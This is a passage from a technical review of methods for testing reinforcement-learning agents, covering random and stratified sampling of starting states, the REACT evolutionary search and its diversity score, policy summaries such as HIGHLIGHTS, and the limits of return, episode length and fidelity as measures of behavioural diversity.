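Some natural definitions put one rollout into several kinds at once. If the kinds are the grid cells that an agent visits, one rollout into an unexplored corner may add ten cells that no other rollout has visited. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which four parts have run exactly once after 99 tests. The hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch and raises that number to 1,021, so the Good-Turing "probability" of a discovery is 1,021/100,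 or 10.21. Building on earlier work by Ma and Chao, they instead count the tests that contain at least one part that has run exactly once. There are three such tests, so the estimate is 3/100. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Their method is the one to use when measuring which cells or regions an agent has covered.

Böhme's framework requires the same input to give the same kind of behaviour every time. A random policy breaks this rule, but he notes that testers can treat random events as part of the input. For an agent, that means drawing a random seed along with the starting state. The results also hold only for the space the tester samples. If every draw has dry roads, the estimate does not cover behaviour on wet roads.

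The most important condition for comparing random with optimised starts is that the sampling distribution must not change during the test. A search changes it on purpose, by drawing more starts near earlier finds. The fuzzer AFL does this too, and in 2018 Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for it. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators made for unguided testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when feedback guides the fuzzer, because the chance of reaching a particular error grows as the search goes on. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk. Good-Turing therefore needs a correction for the guidance before a tester applies it to the rollouts of a guided search such as REACT.

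### Whether more dimensions make random sampling worse

In their first study, Altmann and colleagues varied only the agent's position in the grids. They expected random sampling to "poorly scale" if testers also varied the target's position or the layout, and evolutionary search to cope better. They did not test this in the grids, and random sampling does not always scale poorly. The chance of missing a behaviour is (1 − p)^n, so extra dimensions make random sampling worse only when they reduce p.

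Whether adding numbers to the starting state makes a behaviour harder to find depends on what triggers the behaviour. Suppose a car fails whenever the road is wet, and a tenth of the random starts have a wet road. If the tester adds 65 other numbers and none of them affects the failure, the chance p that a random start exposes it stays at 10%. The tester needs as many draws as before, even though the space to sample is far larger.

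Suppose a failure requires k independent conditions, each of which holds in half of the starts. Then p = (1/2)^k. With six conditions, p is about 1.6%, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 190 draws. With fifteen conditions, it requires about 98,000. If all 66 numbers of a CARLA start had to fall in a particular half of their ranges, p would be around 10⁻²⁰, and random testing would have almost no chance of finding the failure.

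Extra dimensions can also make failures easier to find. If each number has a 1% chance of taking a value that alone causes a failure, p is 14% with 15 numbers and 48% with 66.

The number of dimensions in a starting state is not enough to judge whether random draws will miss a behaviour. In Kang and colleagues' random draws, the CARLA agent failed more often than the walking robot, although a CARLA start has far more numbers. The tasks and agents differ, so this does not show that more dimensions help, but it does show that a few dozen random draws can be enough to find failures even when a starting state has many numbers. Behaviours that need a precise combination of those numbers are harder to find, and a search has an advantage over random draws only if its score improves as starting states get closer to that combination.

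### Spreading the draws out

Independent draws leave gaps and clusters by chance. *Stratified sampling* reduces both by dividing the space into blocks and drawing from each. The 81 cells of FlatGrid11 form nine blocks of 3 by 3. If the five cells that trigger the behaviour all lie in one block, one draw from each block misses them with probability 4/9, or 44%, compared with 56% for nine independent draws. If the five cells lie in five different blocks, the chance of a miss is 55%, so stratifying hardly helps. With one draw from each of n equally likely blocks, the chance of a miss is never higher than (1 − p)^n, the chance for n independent draws.

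However, the number of blocks grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Cutting each of 66 coordinates into just two parts gives 2⁶⁶ blocks, far more than any tester could sample. *Latin hypercube sampling* avoids this by cutting each coordinate into n slices and using every slice once across the n draws. It covers each coordinate evenly, however many there are, which suits behaviours that depend mainly on one coordinate. For behaviours that require a combination of many coordinates, it does little better than independent draws.

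A *space-filling* design places the starts as far apart as possible. In FlatGrid11, a tester could use the middle cell of each 3 by 3 block, so that every untested cell touches a tested one, at least at a corner. This works well if neighbouring starts lead to similar behaviour. Otherwise, a regular pattern may miss the rare behaviour every time, and the tester can report a miss probability only by shifting the pattern at random.

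### How often a behaviour occurs

Random sampling also gives an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, which a search for unusual starts does not provide by itself. If k of n independent rollouts show the behaviour, k/n estimates p with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), regardless of the number of dimensions. Kang and colleagues' 1.6% corresponds to 16 failures in 1,000 draws, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.0% to 2.6%. The figure of 186 draws in the earlier example could therefore be anywhere from about 115 to 300.

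A tester who knows how the agent will be used can estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use by weighting each test rollout by μ_use(s) / μ_test(s), the probability of its start in use divided by its probability in the test. In the five-cell example, each cell has a probability of 1/81 in the test and 1/1,000 in use, so its weight is 0.081, and the estimate of 6.2% becomes 0.5%. The test must give some probability to every start that can occur in use. The estimate is also unreliable if a few starts have very large weights, because it then depends on whether the sample happens to include them.

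A search that returns 50 failing starts does not show how often the agent will fail in use. The starts may be 50 slight variations on a situation that will never arise, or examples of something that happens every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in searches over language model prompts, where optimisation can find behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice. Optimisation can also miss behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input or by stopping before it finds the best answer. Starting states drawn at random from expected use avoid the first problem, but may need an impractical number of rollouts to show anything rare.

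Jones and colleagues try to avoid that much testing by extrapolating from the tail of a random sample. Their prompts correspond to starting states. For each prompt, they measure the probability P that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if no sampled answer shows it. They convert P to a score, ψ = −log(−log P), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. Among these, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they extend the line to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. The method works only if the larger sample comes from the same distribution, and they tested it on samples at most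 a thousand times larger. It also needs a graded measurement for each start, because pass/fail results with no failures provide no tail to extrapolate from. For a deterministic driving agent, a tester might use the smallest gap to another car, but these results do not show whether the same straight line would fit.

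## Searching for starting states that produce different behaviour

Random sampling of starting states doesn't use the results of earlier rollouts. If the agent has walked straight to the target in nine rollouts, it is as likely to do so in the tenth as it was in the first. REACT (revealing evolutionary action consequence trajectories) uses earlier rollouts to choose the next starting states. Altmann and colleagues built it to give a person a small set of rollouts that differ from one another.

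REACT is a *genetic algorithm*, a search that keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the good ones, and discards the worst. It returns its whole population, a set of starting states with the trajectory that follows from each, whereas most genetic algorithms look for a single best candidate.

### How the search works

1. Draw ten starting states at random, each in the form of a string of bits.
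2. Run the policy from each one. If the agent stays in the same state for several steps, keep only one copy of that state in the trajectory.
3. Score each trajectory by how much it differs from those already in the set, then add it to the set.
4. Pick pairs of parents, favouring high scores. Cut both strings at the same random point and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. This is *crossover*.
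5. Copy some of the strings and flip one random bit in each copy. This is *mutation*. The originals stay in the population.
6. Run and score the new starting states one after another. Keep the ten with the highest scores and discard the rest, together with their trajectories.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a fixed number of generations.

In FlatGrid11, a string has six bits for the row and six for the column. If crossover cuts the strings in the middle, the new start has the row of one parent and the column of the other. A cut anywhere else also mixes bits from both parents within one coordinate.

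How far a mutation moves the start depends on which bit it flips. Flipping the first bit of a coordinate moves the start by four or five cells. Flipping the last bit usually changes nothing, because seven or eight neighbouring strings encode the same row. Over all possible strings and bits, about 35% of mutations leave the start in the same cell. If the agent is deterministic, rollouts from these unchanged starts are wasted because they repeat the parent's trajectory and score zero.

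### The score

The score has three ingredients. *Local diversity* is the share of the environment's positions that a trajectory visits:

D_l(τ) = (different positions in τ) / (positions in the environment).

The FlatGrid11 agent's usual path covers 17 of the 81 cells, which gives 0.21. A standstill covers one cell and gives 0.01.

*Certainty* is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

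C(τ) = (1 / |τ|) Σ π(a | s),

where |τ| is the length of the trajectory. A value near 1 means that the agent hardly ever considered anything else.

*Global diversity* is the distance to the nearest trajectory in the set. To compare two trajectories U and V, the search takes every position in U and finds its straight-line distance d to the closest position in V. It does the same from V to U, then averages all these distances:

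δ(U, V) = [Σ d(p, V) + Σ d(q, U)] / (|U| + |V|),

with p running over the positions in U and q over those in V. Global diversity is the smallest such distance to any trajectory t in the set T, divided by the greatest distance M between any two positions in the environment:

D_g(τ, T) = min δ(τ, t) / M.

The *joint score* adds global diversity to a second term, which treats local diversity and certainty as the two coordinates of a point and measures the distance to the nearest point in the set:

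F(τ, T) = D_g(τ, T) + min √[(D_l(τ) − D_l(t))² + (C(τ) − C(t))²].

An exact copy of a trajectory in the set scores zero on both terms.

### Three trajectories scored by hand

An invented grid has five columns and four rows, so 20 cells, with a target in the bottom right corner. Opposite corners are four columns and three rows apart, so the greatest distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. The set so far holds one trajectory, which follows the whole bottom row to the target. This trajectory has five positions, a certainty of 0.9 and a local diversity of 5/20, or 0.25.

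A new rollout starts in the top left corner, follows the top row and then goes down the right side to the target, also with a certainty of 0.9. It visits eight positions. The five cells of the top row are each 3 away from the bottom row, and the remaining three are 2, 1 and 0 away, for a total of 18. In the other direction, the cells of the bottom row are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 away from the new route, for a total of 9. The average distance is 27/13, or 2.08, and dividing by 5 gives a global diversity of 0.42. Local diversity is 8/20, or 0.40, which differs from the first trajectory's by 0.15. Certainty is the same for both, so it adds nothing to the joint score, which is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

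The table compares this rollout with two others, each scored against the bottom-row walk alone.

| New trajectory | Positions | Certainty | Global diversity | Second term | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in the middle of the bottom row and walks to the target | 3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Goes the long way round | 8 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Stands still in the top left corner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1.18 |

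The standstill scores highest even though it has the lowest local diversity of the three. Only the difference from the set counts, so a trajectory can score well by visiting either unusually few or unusually many positions.

### Why the score ignores return

Altmann and colleagues were not looking for the agent's best or worst performances. They also did not make the search aim for a wide spread of returns, because they wanted to use return afterwards to check whether the search had found varied behaviour. If the search had aimed for that spread, finding it would have shown only that the search had met its objective.

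The score is not fully independent of return, even though its formula leaves return out. In FlatGrid11, an agent that reaches the target without visiting any cell twice gets a return of 51 minus the number of cells it visited. Trajectories that score higher because they visit more or fewer cells than the others therefore also have different returns. The check would be stronger in a task where return depends on something other than path length.

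### The settings

Altmann and colleagues kept ten starting states because they expected a person to watch the results, and viewers get tired. Running a larger population and showing only its best ten did not help. In their tests, new states kept entering a larger population for longer, but its top places settled sooner because each new state had more trajectories to differ from. They also wanted the set to include some ordinary behaviour, not only the most extreme cases.

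The search ran for 40 generations. The scores improved little over the last ten, which suggests that a longer run with the same settings would not have helped much.

The search used a crossover rate of 0.75 and a mutation rate of 0.5. Both are fairly high, to keep producing starts far from the existing ones. The researchers compared five pairs of rates. With little crossover and much mutation, the trajectories varied hardly more in length than those from random starts, but their returns still varied more.

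By the paper's formal definition, these rates give about eight new starts from crossover and five from mutation in each generation, or roughly 530 rollouts over 40 generations. Running the agent from all 81 cells and picking the ten best-scoring trajectories would take less than a sixth as many rollouts. In a grid this small, REACT is more useful for choosing which trajectories to show than for searching for them.

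The robot-arm task is a better reason to search because its starting state can be any of about 18 quadrillion strings: the positions of the gripper and the target are encoded as six numbers of nine bits each. The researchers kept 30 starting states and ran 1,000 generations, which would take about 38,000 rollouts at the same rates. Thirty demonstrations are also a lot for a person to watch.

### Weak points in the score

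A trajectory's score depends on when the search evaluates it. Each term in the score uses the smallest distance to any trajectory in the set, so adding trajectories to the set can lower a new trajectory's score but never raise it. In the first generation, the search compares the second trajectory with one other and the tenth with nine. The first has no others to be compared with, so the formula does not define its score.

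Suppose the agent in the small grid also stands still one cell to the right of the top left corner, again with a certainty of 0.5. If the search evaluates the corner first, the corner scores 1.18 and its neighbour 0.20. In the opposite order, the neighbour scores 1.12 and the corner 0.20. Either way the search favours one of the two standstills, so the order does little harm here.

The larger problem is that scores go out of date. The published procedure does not rescore the survivors, so a trajectory that scored well while the set was small can keep its place ahead of a later one that differs more from the current set. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the earliest starting states have an advantage over later ones.

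The search could rescore every trajectory in each generation without new rollouts, because it has already stored the trajectories. But it would have to remove low scorers one at a time. If both standstills were in the set, each would score only 0.20 because of the other, and removing all the low scorers together could lose both.

The researchers say they want trajectories with low certainty, in which the agent makes more varied choices and may fail, but the joint score counts a difference in certainty equally in either direction. If the bottom-row walk had a certainty of 0.5 and the standstill 0.9, the standstill would still score 1.18. In practice, a well-trained agent is usually certain, so the first unusual trajectories will tend to be uncertain ones. Once the set contains a hesitant trajectory, another equally hesitant one earns much less. Scoring differences this way suits a search for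 variety, and the search can also find cases where the agent makes a mistake with full confidence. A tester who wants only hesitant behaviour would need a different score.

The three ingredients also have unequal influence, even though the researchers scaled each to lie between 0 and 1 and added no weights. In FlatGrid11, the usual path and a standstill differ by only 0.20 in local diversity. Certainty can differ by as much as 0.75 if the agent always takes the most probable of its four actions. The second term is the square root of the sum of the two squared differences, so the larger difference dominates. For the standstill in the small grid, certainty alone would make the second term 0.40, and local diversity raises it only to 0.45.

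Continuous spaces have infinitely many positions, so the researchers instead divide the number of different positions visited by the length of the trajectory. A moving robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same point, so the result should be close to 1 for nearly every trajectory, and local diversity would do little to distinguish between them.

Global diversity captures even less, because it compares only positions. Two cars that follow the same line, one at walking pace and one at full speed, have a distance close to zero. The same is true of a robot that carries an object and one that has dropped it, if they take the same route. The formula also does not account for the order of positions, so a walk along a corridor and the same walk in reverse have a distance of exactly zero. The search removes repeated states before scoring, which removes waiting too. An agent that hesitates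 for 40 steps and then follows its usual path therefore scores much like one that sets off at once, except perhaps on certainty.

These omissions matter little in FlatGrid11, where only the position changes and every successful walk ends at the same target. For other tasks, the tester needs a distance that accounts for whatever else matters. Altmann and colleagues note that changes to the layout might require a measure such as the Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another.

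### Evidence for each part of the score

In the first study, the researchers broke the score for FlatGrid11 into its parts, which all rose fairly evenly over the 40 generations. Among the final ten trajectories, those with lower global diversity tended to have a larger second term, which the researchers take as support for using both.

This is weak evidence because the search selects for the sum, so both terms would be expected to rise together. The trade-off among the selected trajectories could also come from the selection, since a trajectory with a low value on one term is kept only if it has a high value on the other. The same pattern could appear even if one term measured nothing of interest.

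A better test is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove part of a method and see what changes. The 2025 sequel includes searches that use only parts of the score. It also includes a search guided by fidelity, a measure of how much the returns in a set differ. In the grids, the full score led to higher fidelity than the reduced scores or random starts, which supports combining the parts. In continuous control, the full score was most informative for policies early in training, while searching for fidelity directly worked better for mature ones. However, fidelity is calculated from returns, so the spread of returns is not an independent check on a search that aims for fidelity.

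None of these results show whether people understand an agent better after watching REACT's demonstrations. Altmann and colleagues left this out of the first study because they said it depends on the task. Such evidence exists for some older methods of showing behaviour to people.

### Picking moments from ordinary runs

A *policy summary* is a short selection of an agent's behaviour for a person to watch. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips from ordinary simulations by looking for states where the choice of action matters. They use the agent's *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

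I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

For a driver, choosing between two streets that take equally long has low importance, while missing a motorway exit has high importance. The algorithm runs the agent and keeps the most important states the agent reaches, along with a few states before and after each one for context. In the experiments, it ran 50 simulations of a Pac-Man game and chose five clips of 40 states each.

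The most important states may all look alike, such as five near misses with a ghost. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Less important states can stay in the summary if they are different enough. REACT also compares new candidates with their nearest neighbour, but it has no separate measure of importance.

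Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people, who watched clips of agents of different ability and chose one to play on their behalf. Participants chose the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first few clips of a run. The more diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further. This is direct evidence that choosing what to show can improve people's judgement, though participants only had to rank agents, not find a hidden fault.

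Summaries of this kind are still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several of them, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a user study. A known weakness is that two agents that act alike in the states that matter most to both can have similar-looking summaries, even if one agent is far better overall (*I Don't Think So*, 2021).

The main limitation for finding rare behaviour is that ordinary runs contain only states the agent reaches. Suppose the FlatGrid11 agent's usual path passes beside a cell where it would stand still. If its Q-values are accurate, the state next to that cell is very important, because one wrong step would lose the agent well over 100 points. But the clip would show the agent walking safely past the cell, so the viewer would never see it stand still. Witty and colleagues' results from unusual states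 suggest that the Q-values may also be inaccurate.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use more than importance to pick their clips. They look for states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, states where its choice of action is unusually certain or uncertain, and states whose estimated value is lower, or higher, than that of every state that can follow. They also show whole sequences that lead from a low point in estimated value to a high point.

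Their measure of uncertainty is the *evenness* of the agent's choices in a state,

ξ = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N,

where p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a and N is the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it uses all actions equally. REACT's certainty is an average over a whole trajectory, so one moment of hesitation in a long walk barely changes it, whereas evenness identifies the state where the hesitation happens.

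They tested the clips with three agents for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One agent had well-tuned settings. Another could see cars from too far away, and it often ran out of moves. The third received a huge penalty for dying in the river. In 2,000 test games, it never died in the river, but it also never finished the first level. Cars hit it 3,604 times, and it ran out of moves 2,396 times.

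People who saw only good moments or only bad ones formed wrong expectations. Clips of both frequently and infrequently visited states gave them a more accurate view of an agent's general ability. This supports REACT's premise that viewers need to see varied behaviour, although the study did not test REACT's method of producing it. The results also show that testers do not always need unusual starts, since the river-fearing agent's problem appeared in every ordinary game.

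Sequeira and Gervasio note that their data can come from training as well as from later runs. Training data include situations that the finished agent avoids, which gives a wider choice of clips, but these clips may show what an earlier version of the policy did. REACT runs the finished policy from each new start and shows the complete trajectory, so a viewer also sees how an unusual situation ends.

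### Searching for ways to reach a state

REACT places the agent directly in a new starting state. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) instead search for sequences of actions that lead to varied states, then let the agent take over partway through. This guarantees that every starting state is reachable. They tested agents for Super Mario Bros., a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level.

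Their method first tries actions one after another, backing up whenever Mario dies, until it has a sequence that completes the level. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines action sequences, beginning with this one. The score for each sequence is

F = 2 × coverage + 1.5 × positive reward + 1 × speed.

Coverage is the number of states that no earlier generation had visited. (The printed formula subtracts the two sets of states in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) The "speed" term is higher when the sequence collects less negative reward, which often means it finishes sooner. All three terms are relative to the best values in the current generation. The search used 50 sequences and 50 generations and kept the best sequence from each generation, which helps keep the collection varied.

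To test an agent, the researchers play the first 20 actions of a random sequence from this collection and let the agent continue. They repeat this with 40 actions, then 60, and so on, so that the starts cover the whole level. At each length, they compare the agent's average reward with the reward from playing the rest of the original sequence.

Reward is part of this score because the sequences also serve as a benchmark. If the agent dies after starting from a state where the original sequence goes on to finish the level, the agent could have succeeded. This comparison serves the same purpose as Kang and colleagues' second trained agent. REACT has no such check, so outside simple grids such as FlatGrid11, a failure in its set may come from a starting state from which success was impossible.

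At the earliest takeover points, only one tested agent did better than the original sequences. It had the smallest set of actions, running and jumping to the right, and had trained for 80,000 episodes. After 20,000 episodes, none of the agents came close to matching the original sequences. An agent that could also move left improved little with further training, possibly because it had many more situations to learn.

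Tappler and colleagues take a second set of starting states from the points where the first search had to backtrack. These *boundary states* are still safe, but a wrong action can make death unavoidable. The agent with the smallest set of actions died in about 10% of tests from these states, and the agent with the largest set died in about 38%. Starting slightly before or after a boundary state exposed failures that did not appear when starting at the boundary states.

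The search for action sequences never runs the agent under test, so a tester can compare several agents from the same starts, provided that the agents share the same actions and the game responds in the same way each time. The search took a few hours on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster. However, the search cannot detect where a particular agent behaves strangely. It looks for states that are new to the search, and the agent may do the same thing in all of them. REACT scores what the agent does after the start, so it can follow up odd behaviour in one agent that another does not share, but it needs a new search for every agent.

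## Return and episode length as measures of behavioural diversity

REACT produces ten starting states with their trajectories, and someone then has to judge whether these trajectories vary more than ten from random starts. Altmann and colleagues consider it very subjective to judge this by looking at the paths, so they also use box plots to compare the returns and lengths of the trajectories in each set.

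In a box plot, the box spans the middle half of the values, from the lower quartile to the upper quartile. Lines called whiskers extend from the box towards the smallest and largest values. Altmann and colleagues interpret a wider range between the whiskers as more diversity and a larger box as a more even spread. This interpretation does not depend on whether the returns are high or low.

Return and episode length require little computation and are widely applicable. They also offer a partly independent check, because the search did not optimise for either, although its formula for local diversity in continuous tasks includes episode length. A spread in returns proves that the trajectories differ, since identical trajectories have identical returns. But returns can differ merely because the agent started in different places.

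### What the boxes and whiskers can hide

Returns that bunch at two extremes can produce a larger box than returns that are spread evenly. Suppose the agent stands still and gets −100 in five of ten FlatGrid11 rollouts, and gets 34 in the other five. The box runs from −100 to 34, a height of 134. Ten returns spaced evenly over the same range give a box of 67. Evenly spread returns produce a box about half as tall as the full range, so a much taller box suggests that the returns bunch at the two ends.

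The whiskers of a box plot can leave out the rarest result. By the most common convention, each whisker stops at the furthest value within 1.5 box heights of the box, and any value beyond that appears as a separate dot. For the returns −100, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 47 and 48, the box runs from 36.5 to 45.5 and the whiskers from 34 to 48. The one failure, −100, is a separate dot, so anyone who compares only the whiskers will overlook it. With just ten rollouts, it is safer to plot all ten values.

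### Two plots of the same number

In the grids, the return of a successful episode is 50 minus its length, so the agent's usual 16-step run in FlatGrid11 has a return of 34. In HoleyGrid11, a similar grid with holes in the floor, Altmann and colleagues report a return of 36 and a length of 14. (The reward formula in the *hyphi gym* documentation would give 51 minus the length, because the last step earns 50 instead of −1, but an extra point on every return doesn't change the spread.) If every rollout succeeds and the agent never waits, the plot of lengths is the plot of returns turned upside down, so a wider range in both plots is a single finding.

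Return no longer depends only on episode length when some episodes end in failure. Falling into a hole subtracts 50 points and ends the episode, so a ten-step walk has a return of 40 if it ends at the target and about −60 if it ends in a hole. Only return distinguishes these two outcomes, because the episodes have the same length.

Waiting also breaks the link between return and recorded length, because REACT removes consecutive repeats of a state before measuring length. Suppose the agent waits in its starting cell for 40 steps and then walks to the target in 10. The episode lasts 50 steps and returns 0, but the recorded length is 10. A reader who has both the return and the recorded length for a rollout can work out how long the agent waited, since 50 − 0 − 10 = 40. A scatter plot with one dot per rollout would allow this, but two separate box plots do not, because they do not show which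 length belongs to which return.

Under the same rule, an agent that stands still for 100 steps has a recorded length of at most 1, because it stays in a single state. An agent that starts beside the target and steps onto it also has a length of 1. The worst possible result in FlatGrid11 therefore appears next to the best one in the plot of lengths, although their returns are −100 and 49. Removing repeats does usefully separate standing still from pacing. An agent that walks back and forth between two cells until time runs out also gets −100, but its recorded length remains 100.

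Altmann and colleagues describe the shorter trajectories in REACT's FlatGrid11 sets as a more compact picture of what the agent has learned, and note that removing repeats contributes to this. A set could also look more compact because it contains more standstills.

### Starting nearer or farther

An agent that always takes a shortest route in FlatGrid11 gets a return of 34 to 49, depending only on where it starts. Altmann and colleagues observe this effect in their random baseline, where returns rise and trajectories become shorter because many of the random starting cells are closer to the target than the one used in training.

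Return and episode length can be misleading measures of behavioural diversity, as two invented sets of rollouts show. In set A, the agent starts at five different distances from the target and always takes a shortest route. In set B, it starts from five cells, all 4 steps from the target, and wanders more each time without ever waiting.

| Steps taken | Return | Shortest path in A | Regret in A | Shortest path in B | Regret in B | Steps ÷ shortest path in B |
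|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 34 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4.0 |

The two sets have identical box plots for return and episode length, even though the agent in set A does the same competent thing every time and the agent in set B gets lost to varying degrees.

*Regret* removes the effect of the starting distance. It is the best return achievable from a starting state minus the return the agent got from it. If the shortest path has d steps and the agent takes n, the regret of a successful episode in the grid is

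(50 − d) − (50 − n) = n − d.

Regret is 0 throughout set A and ranges from 0 to 12 in set B. Dividing the steps taken by the length of the shortest path, n/d, has a similar effect and gives 1 throughout set A. Four unnecessary steps always give a regret of 4, but they triple the length of a 2-step path and add only a quarter to a 16-step one. Regret is better for measuring how many steps a detour adds, and the ratio is better for measuring how odd the route would look to an observer.

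Neither regret nor the ratio works well for failures. An agent that stands still gets a return of −100 from every starting cell, so its returns have no spread. Its regret, however, is 149 if it starts one step from the target and 134 if it starts 16 steps away, while the ratio drops from 100 to 6.25. This spread comes only from the starting distance. Testers should therefore count failures separately and apply regret or the ratio to the successful rollouts.

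Calculating regret also requires the length of the shortest path in the actual layout. According to the documentation of *hyphi gym*, its generated n × m layouts with holes are guaranteed to have a path of n + m − 6 steps, or 16 steps in an 11 × 11 grid. The agent in HoleyGrid11 needed only 14 steps, so using 16 as the minimum would give it an impossible regret of −2. Breadth-first search, which explores cells in order of their distance from the start, finds the true minimum almost instantly. For a walking robot or a car in traffic, nobody knows the best achievable return. The return of a strong second agent can be used instead, but that agent may also fall short of the best, so the estimated regret tends to be too low and may be negative.

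### Two ways round a hole

Correcting for the starting distance does not help distinguish two routes that are equally good. Suppose the target is four cells to the right of the agent, with a hole halfway between them. The agent can go up one cell, right four and down one, or down one, right four and up one. If its policy picks actions at random, it may take either route from the same start. Both routes take 6 steps and have a return of 44 and a regret of 0. Together they pass through 12 cells, and they share only the start and the target.

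The distance measure that guides REACT's search does detect this difference. Across both routes, positions are on average 0.98 cells from the nearest position in the other route. Dividing this by the greatest distance in the grid, 11.3, gives a global diversity of 0.09. Including the second route can therefore raise the search's score, but it will not widen the box plots used to evaluate the search, so the plots can understate the variety in a set as well as overstate it.

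The problem also occurs outside grids. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, describe two poor strategies for a simulated two-legged walker. It can throw itself forward and fall, which earns some reward for fast movement, or stand still, which earns the reward for staying healthy but none for progress. The two strategies could easily earn similar returns, although episode length might distinguish them.

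### When length means distance

In FetchReach, the robot-arm task, every episode lasts 50 steps whether or not the gripper reaches the target. The "length" that Altmann and colleagues plotted for this task in 2024 was the distance the gripper travelled. Their figures for the training environment include a length of about 0.73, which could not be a number of steps.

The distance the gripper travels is a reasonable choice here because it adds information that the return lacks. The return loses 1 point for each step on which the gripper is more than 0.05 from the target, so it measures how long the gripper is away from the target, not how far it moves. A gripper that reaches the target quickly and then keeps moving within 0.05 of it can have both a high return and a long path.

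However, this measure depends on starting distance, as the number of steps in a grid does, because a gripper has to move further to reach a more distant target. Dividing by the straight-line distance corrects for this. Altmann and colleagues give 0.3 as the greatest distance to a target, so a gripper that travels 0.73 has moved at least 2.4 times the straight-line distance.

### Fidelity

The 2025 sequel to the first REACT study combines return and length in a single measure of a set, called *fidelity*. The published abstract of the 2024 study already mentions it, with increases of "up to 400%", as Altmann and colleagues put it. Fidelity is a length-weighted deviation of each return from the mean absolute return. For k trajectories with returns G₁ to G_k, the mean absolute return is

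A = (|G₁| + … + |G_k|) / k.

With the lengths ℓᵢ used directly as weights, the weighted average deviation is

F = Σ ℓᵢ |Gᵢ − A| / Σ ℓᵢ.

Take three rollouts in FlatGrid11: the usual walk (16 steps, return 34), a long detour (40 steps, return 10) and a standstill (100 steps, return −100). The mean absolute return is (34 + 10 + 100)/3 = 48, so the deviations are 14, 38 and 148. The weighted average is

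(16 × 14 + 40 × 38 + 100 × 148) / 156 = 106.

The result depends heavily on how one counts the steps of the standstill. Removing the repeated states reduces its length to 1 and lowers the average from 106 to 33. The trajectory that differs most from the others then has almost no influence on the result.

If all the trajectories in a set are identical and have a positive return, each return equals A, so every deviation is 0 and the fidelity is 0. A deterministic agent that always starts from its training cell in FlatGrid11 must therefore score 0. Any set whose returns vary scores higher, so beating this baseline proves very little.

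Identical returns score above 0 if they are negative. Ten identical standstills each return −100, so A is +100, every deviation is 200, and the fidelity is 200. That is almost twice the fidelity of the varied set of three. The absolute value in A causes this, and an ordinary mean would give a fidelity of 0.

This matters most in FetchReach, where no return is above zero. Each deviation equals |Gᵢ| + A, so if all trajectories have the same weight, the deviations average exactly 2A. Fidelity calculated from raw returns would then measure how badly the agent did, regardless of how spread out the returns were.

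The fidelity values in the 2025 study do not fit raw returns, so the researchers apparently rescaled the returns first. If they scaled all returns to between 0 and 1, identical trajectories would always score 0 and the problem would disappear. The *hyphi gym* documentation mentions layout-dependent reward ranges that could be the basis for such a scale, but it does not connect them with fidelity, so the scaling rule remains uncertain.

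The scaling rule changes the relative sizes of the deviations as well as the units. With raw returns of 34 and −100, A is 67, and the failure deviates from A about five times as much as the success (167 against 33). If the returns are rescaled so that −100 becomes 0 and 49 becomes 1, the same two returns become 0.90 and 0, and both deviate from A by 0.45. Percentage increases in fidelity are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

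### What fidelity means elsewhere

In research on explaining agents, fidelity usually means how accurately an explanation reflects what the agent does. EDGE is an early explanation method from 2021. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, it predicts the final reward of an episode and identifies the steps that mattered most for it, such as those that led to a defeat in the video game Pong.

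Researchers check such an explanation by disturbing the steps it marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent does. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites EDGE for this approach and explains that a larger drop in performance means higher fidelity, if researchers disturb the same number of steps each time. They can also disturb the steps marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

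*RICE* (2024) uses a version of this test from a later method, StateMask. It finds the window of steps with the highest average importance, replaces the agent's actions there with random ones, and measures the average change in reward, d. The score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

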